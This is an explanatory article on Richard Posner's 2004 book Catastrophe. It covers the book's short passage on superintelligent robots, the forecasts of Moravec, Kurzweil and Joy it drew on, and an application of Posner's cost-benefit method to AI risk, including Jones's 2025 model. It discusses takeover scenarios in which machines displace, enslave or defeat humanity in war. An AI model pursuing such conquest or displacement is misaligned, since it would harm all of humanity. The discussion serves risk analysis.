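# Richard Posner on superintelligent machines as a catastrophic risk

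## Posner, his 2004 book and the technologists he drew on

Richard Posner (1939–2026) was an American judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, the use of economic theory to study legal rules and institutions. President Ronald Reagan appointed him in 1981 to the federal appeals court in Chicago, where he sat until 2017. He described his judging as pragmatic, and his opinions ranged from conservative to liberal. His 1973 textbook on law and economics is still in print, and he also wrote dozens of other books and thousands of judicial opinions, according to ABC News' *Richard Posner, prolific legal scholar and outspoken appeals court judge, dies* (2026). He died on 10 November 2026, aged 87.

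### The book

In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (Oxford University Press, 2004), Posner went well outside law to write about catastrophic risks, meaning those whose worst case could end advanced civilization, humanity or life on Earth. The book gives one chapter to each of four questions: what the risks are and how catastrophic they are, why societies do so little about them, how to evaluate them and the possible responses, and how to reduce them. The opening chapter sorts the risks by origin into four classes: natural catastrophes, such as an asteroid impact; scientific accidents; other unintended results of human activity, such as global warming; and catastrophes caused deliberately, such as a bioterrorist attack.

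The legal scholar Edward Parson reviewed the book at length for an economics journal in *The Big One* (Parson, 2007) and found four general claims in it. First, the risks are likely enough to deserve serious examination, and some are growing. Second, they get too little attention, partly because people find it hard to think clearly about them. Third, a simple framework based on cost-benefit analysis, which weighs the cost of a precaution against the harm it should prevent, can help even when the probabilities are little better than informed guesses. Fourth, applying that framework suggests that societies should be doing substantially more about the risks.

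Posner developed these claims through one example from each class: asteroids, a runaway reaction in a particle accelerator, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. He excluded other candidates early, either because they were too small (earthquakes, volcanoes) or because they would need decades of further science. Parson puts superintelligent machines that attack or enslave humans in the second group.

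Parson thought the whole book was hasty and that long passages on the science read like unprocessed summaries of other people's work, though he found several of the large arguments persuasive. The risk researcher Baruch Fischhoff was more favorable. His review in Issues in Science and Technology, *Thinking about the indeterminate*, describes the book as a study of how to prepare for events with extreme consequences and indeterminate probabilities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later listed it among three serious recent books on threats to humanity's survival (Bostrom 2009). The philosopher John Leslie, who wrote one of the others, put the chance that humanity would fail to survive the next five centuries at 30 percent. The astronomer Martin Rees, who wrote the other, gave humanity no better than even odds of surviving the twenty-first century. Posner gave no number but called the risk "significant".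 All three judgments cover every cause combined, not AI alone.

Strong AI here means machine intelligence that equals or exceeds human intelligence in all areas. Some philosophers use the phrase to mean a machine that truly has a mind, and the difference matters below. Superintelligence means an intellect far better than the best humans in nearly every field. Popular writers often use a lower threshold. Scientific American's *Our Final Invention*, for example, uses the word for any AI more intelligent than humans.

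By 2004 the roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy had done much to introduce general readers to the prospect of superintelligent machines. It is unconfirmed which of their texts Posner cites in his notes. Their arguments are still worth setting out in full because they show what a well-read outsider could have learned about machine intelligence when Posner wrote his book.

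### Forecasts from computing power

Moravec and Kurzweil both estimated how much computation a brain performs, measured how fast computers were improving, and projected the year in which computers would match the brain.

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993), who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated how much computing a program would need to match the retina's results at the retina's speed. He chose the retina because it is the best understood large circuit in the human nervous system, and its four layers of nerve cells detect edges and motion, as robot vision programs do. He estimated a billion computations per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second), about the power of an average supercomputer of the day. He then scaled up from the retina to the whole brain and arrived at ten trillion operations per second, or 10 million MIPS.

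He took his rate of improvement from the historical record, in which machine calculation had grown a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century. In a talk the following year, *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) estimated that the brain was equivalent to a million personal computers. At the historical rate, a millionfold gain would take forty years, until the mid-2030s. That date fits his timetable for "universal" robots, general-purpose machines that would run programs for physical work as a personal computer runs programs for office work. The 1993 version of the timetable follows.

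| Generation | Dates | Power (MIPS) | Comparable to | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | General perception, handling and movement |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learning from its own successes and failures |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | Simulating the world before acting |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 | Human | Reasoning |

A first-generation robot in an awkward kitchen would keep failing until someone changed the kitchen or the software. A second-generation robot would make some false starts and then find a way around the problem. A third-generation robot would rehearse the job in simulation and probably get it right the first time. A fourth-generation robot would accept a goal as vague as "earn a living" or "make a smarter robot" and work out the steps.

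Moravec gave an evolutionary explanation for why reasoning comes last. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to become good at seeing and moving, while abstract thought is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old and humans are not very good at it. Computers had already proved theorems and played strong chess, but no robot could pick up the chess pieces as well as an average person. He therefore expected conventional AI research to keep perfecting reasoning on its own, while robotics slowly developed the underlying skills of perception and movement.

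The figures are less precise than the table suggests. Its human-class figure is 3 million MIPS, the extrapolation from the retina gives 10 million, and the 1994 talk gives 30 million for the same generation, with no change in the dates. But if computing power grows a thousandfold every twenty years, a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing power shifts the predicted date by less than seven years. The forecast would fail if hardware stopped improving, or if the hardware arrived without software to make it think.

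Kurzweil tried to deal with both weaknesses. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he started from Moore's law, the observation that chipmakers fit about twice as many transistors on a chip every couple of years, and argued that it was only the latest part of a much longer curve. He restated the case in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), with a plot of 49 calculating machines from across the twentieth century. Computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years up to 1950, every two years up to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Kurzweil attributed this to what he called the law of accelerating returns, which holds that an evolutionary process speeds up because it builds on its earlier products, including better tools for making the next ones. He expected silicon to reach its limits around 2020 and some other technology to take over.

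The argument depends heavily on that last step. The philosopher John Searle, reviewing the 1999 book in The New York Review of Books, remarked drily that the assurance that the curve will continue rests on a law Kurzweil himself had invented. Past successions from one technology to the next are some evidence that another will follow, but they don't guarantee it.

Kurzweil based his dates on the curve. He predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the brain's processing power by around 2020. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, a review of the book, adds that scanners good enough to map an entire brain would arrive between 2020 and 2025. Kurzweil expected engineers to solve the software problem by copying the brain's methods. Computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029, a date that the publisher of a later Kurzweil book traces to the 1999 book.

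Kurzweil estimated that the human brain performs 20 million billion calculations per second, two thousand times Moravec's estimate. Yet he predicted that computers would reach human level slightly earlier, because he assumed their power doubled every year, while Moravec assumed it doubled every two years. At Kurzweil's rate, a two-thousandfold increase takes about eleven years. The closeness of their dates is weak evidence that either was right, because their wide disagreements about the brain and the pace of computing happened to cancel out.

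Kurzweil expected machines to surpass humans mainly because they could copy what they learned. A machine could pass its knowledge to billions of others at once, whereas a person who has learned French cannot transfer it to a friend, because nobody can download the patterns of connections between brain cells that store it. He also expected machines to design their own next generation without human help, and Moravec expected the same of his fourth-generation robots. Kurzweil's dates imply that the first programs with human-level ability would run on hardware far more powerful than a human brain, since he expected the average personal computer of 2029 to have the power of 1,000 brains.

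Searle's main objection was that a computer manipulates symbols that mean nothing to it, and that simulating a mind does not produce one, just as simulating a stomach does not digest a pizza. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, examined 200 million positions a second but, in Searle's view, knew nothing about chess. This objection challenges strong AI in the philosophers' sense, and it is a serious problem for anyone who plans to upload their mind to a computer. But it gives no reason to think computers would be less dangerous. Deep Blue won whether or not it understood chess, and Searle granted, for the sake of argument, everything Kurzweil predicted about what computers would do.

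### The same future, welcomed and feared

Neither Moravec nor Kurzweil was warning of a danger. The scholar of religion Robert Geraci and his co-author Simon Robinson treat them as founders of a modern apocalyptic movement, which Moravec started and Kurzweil popularized. Geraci and Robinson's *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (2019) describes a future in which people exchange their bodies for machine ones and so keep up with the AIs, and the resulting society spreads through the universe. Kurzweil saw no contest between humans and machines because he expected the two to merge. Moravec wrote that humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or else transformed itself.

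Moravec was cheerful about this future but did see hazards. He imagined fully automated companies supporting a retired human race, which would keep the vote and live off taxes on the companies. To control the companies, he proposed building corporate law into their characters, much like the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. He conceded that the machines might interpret these laws creatively, so the rules would need a period of tuning, and that accident or malice could still produce a rogue with superhuman intelligence and unpleasant goals. He expected law-abiding machines to band together to suppress it. That defence works only if most of the machines are sound to begin with. He thought freely growing superintelligence too dangerous for Earth and assigned it to outer space.

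Joy accepted much the same forecast but drew the opposite conclusion. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, made news partly because he was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Markoff (2000) reported it as a break with the high-technology industry's usual optimism. Joy grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building machines and materials at the scale of molecules) and warned, according to Dixon's (2000) summary in *Manifest Technology*, that the three could make humans an endangered species.

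In Joy's argument, these technologies share the ability to self-replicate. A bomb goes off once, but an engineered microbe, a molecular machine or a robot that can build more of its kind may multiply from a single release, so the harm from one mistake or malicious act has no natural limit. Joy added that nuclear weapons require rare materials and large installations, while the newer technologies would depend mostly on knowledge, which a small group could acquire. His timeline for robots was close to the enthusiasts'. He expected computing power to reach the human level by about 2030, and thought it a short step from an intelligent robot to a robot species that makes improved copies of itself.

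The argument fits some members of the group better than others. Microbes already replicate, but robots' bodies would multiply slowly at first because they need mines, factories and power. Copying a robot's software takes almost no effort, and both Joy's fear and Kurzweil's hope rest on this. Kurzweil expected machines to advance quickly because they could easily share what they learn, which is also a reason to doubt that anybody could recall them.

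Joy proposed relinquishment, by which he meant that scientists and governments should stop developing technologies that are too dangerous and, if necessary, stop pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. He cited the American decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent. The parallel is imperfect because giving up research on genes or intelligent machines, unlike giving up a weapon, also means giving up the medicines and useful products that the research leads to.

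In a reply to Joy, Brown and Duguid recalled the 1950s, when enthusiasts promised a nuclear generator in every home and pessimists foresaw nuclear apocalypse, each expecting to be proved right. The comparison weakens the predictions of Moravec and Kurzweil at least as much as Joy's, since his timetable was nearly the same as theirs. It is a good reason to distrust confident dates but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, because nuclear weapons did arrive even though household reactors never did.

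## What Catastrophe says about superintelligent robots

Posner's discussion of intelligent machines is very short. Stone's review for the University of Miami Law Review, *Anti-Prognostication* (2005), goes through it step by step and cites only pages 41 and 42. By page 44, the book has moved on to greenhouse gases.

Catastrophe lists the robots among the scientific accidents, alongside particle accelerators, self-replicating nanomachines and genetically modified plants and animals. Posner's classes depend partly on what humans intend, so a robot uprising is an accident if nobody meant to cause one, even though the robots attack on purpose. If a government built robots to exterminate its enemies, they would belong with bioterrorism among the deliberate catastrophes. In Stone's paraphrase, someone programs a robot with an algorithm that could enslave or destroy humanity, but Stone doesn't specify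 whether the programmer would want that result, so the catastrophe could belong to either class.

### Salmon, chess and war

Posner had just discussed genetically modified salmon, which might escape into the wild and outcompete and destroy the native fish. According to Stone, he then argued that intelligent robots might one day be to humans what the modified salmon are to the native ones. The robots would be superior in the Darwinian sense, meaning better at surviving and multiplying.

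On this argument, robots could displace people without being hostile, by taking the land, energy and materials that people live on. An engineered salmon displaces other salmon in the same way, by taking their food, though nobody designed it to wipe them out and it has no such aim. The comparison is weaker in other respects. Salmon breed without help, but robots could hardly begin to compete until machines ran a good part of the economy. The two kinds of salmon also want the same things, whereas a robot's goals depend on how it is built.

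In his other analogy, which is about power, Posner wrote that "the game of chess is modeled on war" and that robots "several generations from now may be able to beat any nation in a war". Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov by 3.5 games to 2.5 in 1997, a year after losing to him. Posner admitted that chess is an imperfect model, because the players never run short of resources and have only a limited number of possible moves. Stone added that chess players can see the whole board, which generals cannot. He thought poker was a better comparison, and the poker programs of the time were no match for a human expert. Programs have since beaten leading professionals at poker, so Stone's objection is now much weaker. Posner's point about resources still holds, because even an army that plans well needs fuel and spare parts.

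*Posner's Catastrophes, and Ours* (2006), a hostile libertarian review in Mises Daily, quotes Posner as saying that superintelligent robots might "kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us", with mind control to prevent any revolt, as in the film *The Matrix*. The last two outcomes would leave people alive but still fit his definition of a catastrophe, which includes the end of advanced civilization. Slavery is the hardest to believe, because machines that could outthink and outwork people would have little use for their labor.

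None of this explains why a robot that could win a war would start one. The salmon analogy gives a reason for indifference, and the chess analogy shows only that the robots might win. Stone does not report a comparison of humans with chimpanzees, an endorsement of Kurzweil's view that machines would rapidly overtake humans after matching them, or an assurance that careful programming would prevent harm. Stone's summary is short, though, so the book may contain them.

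### The software problem

Posner gave a reason for thinking the danger was not close. He wrote that the difficulty in building a computer with the abilities of a human brain is "not the hardware but software". This is the weak point in the forecasts of Moravec and Kurzweil, who based their dates on when there would be enough computing power.

Stone thought Posner was overestimating the difficulty and cited Alan Turing, the mathematician who helped found computer science. Turing held that a table of behavior could capture every feature of the brain relevant to thought, and that a computer could therefore emulate it. He also proposed a test in which a machine is credited with intelligence if people cannot tell its answers from a human's. But if Turing was right, that shows only that suitable software can exist, not that anyone will write it soon. Stone also cited Moravec, who did give dates,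 though they rested largely on the hardware trend whose relevance Posner was questioning.

Stone also suggested that the danger may not depend on whether machines are conscious. Stone suspected that Posner would disagree, but the chess argument does not require consciousness.

In a later passage, Posner questioned whether the enthusiasts' best case would be good. The economist David Friedman had counted the conversion of humans into nearly immortal "near-gods" among the possible benefits of scientific progress. Posner replied (on pages 148 and 149, reproduced in a page of quotations titled *Richard Posner*) that such a change might itself be "a form of extinction rather than a boon". He observed that people say early hominids died out, not that they became us. By that standard, the happier future that Kurzweil described, in which people merge with their machines, could be another way to lose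 humanity. The argument is open to challenge, because a person who changes gradually and willingly may not regard the result as a death.

### Remote or improbable?

Posner gave no probability for conquest by robots. The only indication of timing in the reported passage is "several generations from now", which could mean human or robot generations. Three or four human generations would put the danger around the end of the twenty-first century. Three or four robot generations, at ten years each on Moravec's timetable, would put it in the 2030s or 2040s.

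Posner wrote that the number of extreme catastrophes with a "more than negligible probability" of occurring this century was "alarmingly great". Like the "significant" risk that Bostrom reports, this does not single out AI, so it helps little in determining how he viewed AI risk.

According to Stone, Posner considered the risk from extraterrestrials negligible because inhabited planets may be too far apart for travel and advanced civilizations may have destroyed themselves first. He thus judged that danger improbable, whereas Parson says he excluded superintelligent machines because the science was decades away. Stone describes similar reasoning about nanomachines, which Posner thought so distant that people would have plenty of time to learn about them before responding. Nanotechnologists had already issued guidelines against letting the machines run on power sources found in nature, such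 as sunlight, but Stone mentions no equivalent for robots.

Remoteness and improbability are easy to confuse when risks are given as annual figures. A large asteroid strike is improbable but not remote, because it is as likely next year as in any other year. Superintelligence was remote in 2004 without being improbable. Its chance of arriving in 2005 was practically nil, but almost nothing followed from that about 2040. Posner later converted an annual asteroid risk of 1 in 75 million into a risk of roughly 1 in 750,000 over a century. This works because the yearly risk stays about the same. The same conversion would be badly misleading for a danger that starts near zero and grows as the technology improves.

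That calculation comes from "Public policy towards catastrophe", Posner's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of expert essays edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). He also argued there that if the disastrous effects of global warming were safely at least fifty years away, it would make sense to wait, avoiding heavy costs now and letting science find a cheap solution.

This rule suits AI poorly. Moravec expected machines that could reason by 2030 or 2040, well within fifty years of Posner's book. Posner didn't have to believe him, but the rule applies only if we are confident that the harm is far off. The unsolved software problem makes the date uncertain, so the harm could come soon.

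The rule also assumes that progress will bring the remedy. Research into intelligent machines may teach people how to control them, but unlike research into clean energy, which does not warm the planet, it also brings the dangerous machines closer.

Preparation also takes time. Posner himself pointed out in the 2008 chapter that an asteroid defense would cost far more to build in one year than in ten, and that the same was true of other crash programs. If dangerous machines are forty years away and learning to control them will take thirty, work can wait ten years. If the machines are only twenty-five years away, work should have started five years ago. Someone who cannot tell which case is real has a strong reason to start now.

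The best argument for waiting is that early work might be wasted. In 2004 nobody knew what design a superintelligent machine would have, and an expensive program to control the wrong kind would have achieved little. That is a good reason to start small, with basic research and someone to watch for signs that the danger is getting closer. The Center for Catastrophic-Risk Assessment and Response, which Posner proposed in the book, could have kept watch. So remoteness can justify a small budget, but not ignoring the problem. Posner came close to saying this in 2008, when he rejected the idea that long-run threats can safely wait because future generations will be richer. He called that complacency "unwarranted", since a catastrophe could leave them poorer. His examples were climate change, nuclear and biological attacks, cosmic impacts and volcanic eruptions.

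### The Matrix and Terminator 3

Posner held science fiction partly responsible for the public's lack of concern. According to WBUR's *Preparing for Catastrophe* (2005), he warned that because catastrophes in fiction often fail to happen, people underrate the real threats. Mises Daily also reports his complaint that people dismiss catastrophes as "the stuff of science fiction". Stone instead read him as saying that novels and films sometimes exaggerate the risks. Both readings could be right if exaggerated dangers are easier to dismiss, but the first fits the book better, since Posner's main complaint there is that catastrophic risks are neglected.

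He made a related point about scientists: "After enough false prophecies of doom, people stop paying attention." His example was the astronomer Carl Sagan, who warned during the 1991 Gulf War that burning oil fields could cause crop failures like those that followed Tambora's 1815 eruption. Anyone who confidently predicts when dangerous machines will arrive runs the same risk.

Posner nevertheless used a lot of science fiction. *Mises Daily* lists *Armageddon*, *Deep Impact*, *Outbreak*, *The Matrix* and *Terminator 3* among his references, along with Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*, and remarks that the genre he blames "fuels his own imagination". Parson found his account of *The Matrix* detailed and affectionate. Posner got his picture of slavery without revolt from that film, in which machines keep human bodies captive while the minds live in a simulated world. *Terminator 3*,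 in which a military computer network starts a nuclear war, is closer to his argument from chess, though the review does not say what he took from it.

Posner can consistently complain about science fiction and also borrow from it, since a film can make an unfamiliar danger easy to picture and history has no example of conquest by machines. But he gives little other support for the danger from robots. A reader who doubts *Armageddon* can check his figures on how often asteroids of different sizes hit the Earth. For robots, the reported evidence consists of a chess match, a fish and a movie, which probably would not have persuaded someone who already thought the subject was science fiction.

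### The complaint of neglect

In a January 2005 post on the Bayesian Investor Blog, a self-described somewhat libertarian stock market speculator praised Posner's summary of the risks as thorough but was disappointed that AI got so little attention. He guessed that this was because Posner's expertise was in law and economics, while AI was more of an engineering problem, which better laws were unlikely to solve.

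Posner's remedies lend the guess some support, but his judgment about timing better explains why he treated robots and asteroids differently. The reforms that Stone discusses in connection with AI are legal ones. Law students might have to show proficiency in a natural science, and a special court would hear scientific cases without juries, its judges sitting at a round table with neutral scientists. It is hard to see how either reform would make a robot safer. But Posner also wrote at length about asteroids, which law and economics can't deflect.

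The book's publicity also left out AI. The publisher's description of Posner's paperback lists an asteroid, runaway warming, nanomachines, engineered smallpox and a particle accelerator accident as possible extinction events. When he presented the book at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, he spoke about bioterrorism, asteroids, the accelerator and abrupt warming, according to Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*.

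He seems to have said little about AI afterwards. WisBlawg's *Judge Posner Guest Blogger at Lessig Blog This Week* (2004) noted that he was writing guest posts for the law professor Lawrence Lessig's blog in August 2004. One is titled 'Back to "The Matrix" (II)', but it begins by thanking an economist of virtual worlds for his comments, which suggests that it was about simulation rather than conquest by machines. It is unconfirmed whether he ever discussed the danger on the blog he shared with the economist Gary Becker. His 2008 chapter never mentions AI or robots, though it would have been the natural place to return to the subject. In the foreword to the same volume, Rees wrote that a superintelligent machine could be the last invention humans ever need to make.

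## Posner's cost-benefit method and its application to AI

Although Posner did not quantify the danger from AI, his method needs so few inputs that anyone can try applying it to AI. It starts with expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss if it happens. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, illustrated this with the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004. If such a wave kills 250,000 people once a century on average, the expected loss is 2,500 deaths a year. Teaching coastal residents the warning signs and installing sirens would probably cost less than those deaths are worth, while moving everyone inland would usually cost more. He stressed that the annual cost of protection must be compared with the annual expected loss, not the whole death toll.

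To compare deaths with dollars, Posner used the value of a statistical life, which is the money value of avoiding one expected death. Sunstein (2005), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, explains how economists calculate it. If workers are typically paid an extra $600 a year for accepting a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, then 10,000 of them together are paid $6 million for one expected death. The value of a statistical life is then $6 million, which doesn't mean that any of these workers would accept certain death for that sum.

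The probability of many catastrophes is unknown, so Posner used what he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. He divided the yearly spending against a risk by the loss the catastrophe would cause. The result is the yearly probability at which the spending would equal the expected loss. If the real probability seems much higher than that, society is probably spending too little. Parson traces the idea to the judge Learned Hand, who ruled in 1947 that a person is negligent for omitting a precaution that costs less than the expected harm.

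For an asteroid ten kilometers across, Posner counted 6 billion deaths, doubled them to allow for future people who would never live, and valued each life at $50,000, for a total loss of $600 trillion. The United States was spending about $4 million a year on asteroid risk. Dividing that by the loss gives an implied yearly probability of 1 in 150 million. Scientists expect such an impact once every 50 to 100 million years, so Parson thought the budget might be about right.

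Posner got a very different result for a two-kilometer asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people. He valued these lives at $2 million each, for a loss of $3 quadrillion, so the same $4 million implies a probability of about 1 in 750 million. The estimated probability is about 1 in 250,000, which is 3,000 times as high. He concluded that the country should spend more.

### The price of a life

By these figures, killing a quarter of humanity is five times as bad as killing all of it, because Posner cut the value of a life about a hundredfold, from the usual few million dollars, whenever the probability of death was below one in a million. He claimed that people pay less per unit of risk to avoid a smaller risk, not just less in total.

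Parson found none of Posner's reasons for a lower value of life persuasive. Posner argued that studies of the value of life do not cover such tiny risks. Parson replied that they could hardly do so, since even at $5 million a life a person would pay only $5 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk, and that missing data is no evidence for a lower value. Posner also argued that people ignore very small risks. They often do, but they tend to overestimate risks that are unknown, uncontrollable or dreaded, and conquest by robots fits all three descriptions. Finally, Posner argued that because willingness to pay stops being proportional to risk when risks are very large, it may also do so when they are very small. Parson answered that in the standard theory, the value per unit of risk becomes constant once the risk falls below about 1 in 1,000.

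Sunstein notes that Posner called $50,000 a conservative figure and thought higher ones reasonable. Parson adds that a higher value would only strengthen the case for protection. For the large asteroid, it would change the conclusion. At $2 million a life, extinction costs $24 quadrillion, and spending $4 million a year implies a probability of 1 in 6 billion. The budget that looked about right at $50,000 a life would then be at least sixty times too small.

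### A worked example for AI

The following example does not come from Posner or his reviewers. Suppose the world spends $100 million a year (a hypothetical figure) to keep superintelligent machines from destroying humanity, and that the loss would be the 12 billion present and future lives that Posner counts.

| Value of a life | Total loss | Yearly probability implied by $100 million | Expected yearly loss if the risk is 1 in 10,000 a year |
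|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $600 trillion | 1 in 6 million | $60 billion |
| $2 million | $24 quadrillion | 1 in 240 million | $2.4 trillion |

If the risk is 1 percent a century, it is about 1 in 10,000 a year, which is 600 times the implied probability in the first row and 24,000 times the one in the second. At that level of risk, $100 million is far too little under either row.

Posner's rule for choosing between the rows is that the lower value applies if the probability is below one in a million. But nobody knows the probability, and a trivial change in the estimate that crossed this threshold would multiply the expected loss by forty, from about $600 million a year to $24 billion.

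The choice of time period causes the same trouble. A risk of 1 in 5 million a year falls below the line, but over a decade it becomes 1 in 500,000, above the line. Figures in Fischhoff's review in Issues in Science and Technology illustrate this. Perhaps 1 car trip in 5 million ends in a fatal accident, yet about 1 American in 100 dies in traffic. Under Posner's rule, each victim would be worth $50,000 if we priced the risk by the trip and millions if we priced it by the lifetime. For AI, the same deaths would be valued more highly as the machines got nearer and the yearly risk rose. It is better to drop the cut, as Parson's objections suggest, and use the second row.

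### How can anyone know that spending is too low?

Fischhoff thought the book's weakest link was Posner's claim that society was doing too little about risks whose size he did not know. The inverse method partly answers this objection, because it requires only a judgment about whether the risk is above or below the implied figure, not an estimate of the risk itself. Even if each life is valued at $50,000, anyone who thinks spending $100 million a year is enough has to believe that the risk from AI is below about 1 in 60,000 over a century. Many people who would refuse to name a probability would also hesitate to be that confident about a machine nobody has built.

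Still, someone has to make the judgment, and a person who thinks the scenario is nonsense can keep the probability at zero. Posner was not always comfortable with his numbers. The sociologist Kieran Healy (2004), in *Invading the Moon*, pointed out that Posner concedes in the book that pricing extremely unlikely disasters is essentially arbitrary. A year later Healy (2005), in *Posner forgets himself again*, complained that Posner had abandoned the method when a reader of The Washington Post asked him to compare terrorism with car accidents.

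The spending figure can be disputed too. For a bioterrorist attack that kills 100 million Americans, Posner divided $2 billion a year in biodefense spending by a loss of $1 quadrillion to get an implied probability of 1 in 500,000. Ronald Bailey, writing in Reason, objected that intelligence work, military operations and ordinary medical research also protect against such an attack. He guessed that counting them would raise the implied probability to between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. One could likewise count computer security and routine software testing as protection against AI. But for the implied probability to reach 1 in 10,000, total spending would have to be $60 billion a year at the lower value of life and $2.4 trillion a year at the higher one.

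Parson's main technical objection is that the right amount to spend depends on how much spending lowers the risk, which Posner's ratio leaves out. Economists measure this effect as an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity is constant, the best level of spending is the expected loss multiplied by the elasticity, so Posner's ratio gives the right answer only if the elasticity is exactly one. The right budget is zero if nothing can reduce the risk, however terrible it is, and may be far below the expected loss if a cheap measure would eliminate the risk.

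Parson tolerated the method for rough comparisons between numbers that are far apart, as they are in the AI example. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, doubling the budget from $100 million to $200 million would pay for itself if it cut the risk by one part in 600, or one part in 24,000 at the higher value of life. That is a small reduction to expect from a research program, but it isn't guaranteed, since the same research could also hasten the development of the dangerous machines.

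### Charles Jones's model

A recent economic model includes the factor that Posner left out. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) cites Posner's book as an early work that used the value of life to argue for large spending against such risks. Jones begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. Posner doubled the deaths to allow for future people, but Jones's main case gives future people no weight.

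In the model, society decides how much of its income to spend on safety over a period, usually ten years, at the end of which AI either kills everyone or does not. Spending reduces consumption now but improves the chance of living out the rest of one's life. At the best level of spending,

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where s is the share of income that goes to safety, η is the elasticity, δ is the risk of extinction and V is the value of a person's remaining life, about 180 times a year's consumption. This is Parson's correction in different symbols. With an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, Jones gets 1.8 percent.

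In the full model, Jones assumes that extinction has a 1 percent chance if society spends nothing, that money can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Halving the initial risk reduces the figure to 8.3 percent, and counting one future generation raises it to 29.5 percent. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The best spending level averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

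These percentages look too high, even on the paper's own assumptions. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. It reduces the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The equation appears to compare a share of ten years' income with a value of life measured in single years' income. Following Posner's advice to match annual costs with annual losses would have avoided this. A 1 percent risk over a decade is 0.1 percent a year, so the rough calculation gives about 0.18 percent of GDP, not 1.8 percent. With the same correction, the first dollar of safety spending in the full model would return only about 40 cents, so the best policy in the main case would be to spend nothing. With the other inputs unchanged, spending would be worthwhile only if the risk over the decade were above roughly 2.4 percent.

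That result is not a good reason to spend nothing, because it depends heavily on how effectively spending reduces the risk. Under Jones's assumptions, spending a ten-thousandth of a year's GDP, roughly $3 billion in the United States, removes less than a ten-thousandth of the removable risk. The same amount spent on early research in a neglected field could easily remove more.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that society should be willing to pay at least 10 percent of its consumption every year to avoid the risk, even if that risk is at the low end of expert estimates. But they assume the payment guarantees a good outcome, so the figure doesn't show how much to spend on research that may fail. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a superintelligence with the wrong goals will harm people, without examining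 what incentives it would have to harm or help them. Posner's story of robots at war also leaves out these incentives.

### Precaution and the "near-gods"

A safety budget assumes that somebody will build the machines. Posner asked whether to go ahead at all with a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which had a remote chance of destroying the Earth. He guessed that its benefits were worth $250 million a year, which left a net gain of $400 million over its lifetime. He put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10 million a year and the loss at $600 trillion, for an expected loss of about $500 million over ten years, so he concluded that the accelerator wasn't worth the risk. Parson showed that a different published bound on the probability, 1 in 500 million, cuts the expected loss to $10 million and reverses the conclusion. The same calculation for AI would be even less stable,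 because the benefits are as hard to guess as the danger.

For such close calls, Posner proposed what he called a modest version of the precautionary principle. He rejected the usual principle, which calls for regulation even when the science is uncertain, as too vague. In his version, further growth in rich countries is unlikely to justify an increase in catastrophic risk, because people there already consume so much that it would add little to their welfare. He pointed out that happiness is only weakly related to wealth and that the rich spend much of their extra income on status. Parson thought Posner might well be right but found his principle barely less vague than the original.

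He took a similar view of the greatest benefit anyone had claimed for technology, David Friedman's nearly immortal "near-gods". Posner suggested that such a change might itself be a form of extinction, and called it a dubious plus, "certainly less of one than extinction would be a minus". This would be a strong argument against risking humanity for faster computers or cheaper goods. It is weaker when the benefit is better medicine, and it hardly applies to people in poor countries, who are far from the point where more income stops helping. In earlier work, Jones found that people might reasonably accept quite large risks from AI if it also lowered their chance of dying from other causes. That makes sense for someone who expects to die of disease anyway, but it leaves out the future people whom Posner counted, who would lose everything if humanity went extinct.

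Sunstein offered a sharper rule for cases where nobody can assign a probability. His Anti-Catastrophe Principle tells governments to choose the policy with the least bad worst case, provided the cost is not huge and the precaution creates no catastrophic risk of its own. A research program on controlling AI easily passes this test, but a worldwide ban might not. Posner reasoned similarly about abrupt global warming. He thought nobody could assign it a probability, so he stopped calculating and argued that modest emissions cuts would buy an option to stop the warming more cheaply later. Early research on AI would buy the same kind of option.

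Worst-case reasoning can be taken too far. The economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argued that when the probabilities of catastrophes are poorly known, extreme outcomes can overwhelm an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. According to Econlib, the economist William Nordhaus replied that by this reasoning the world should pay $10 trillion to avoid a 1 in 100 billion chance of an asteroid strike. Posner's much-mocked valuation of the human race at $600 trillion at least avoids this result, because it makes removing a 1 in 100 billion chance of extinction worth $6,000.

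### Which of his proposals would reach AI?

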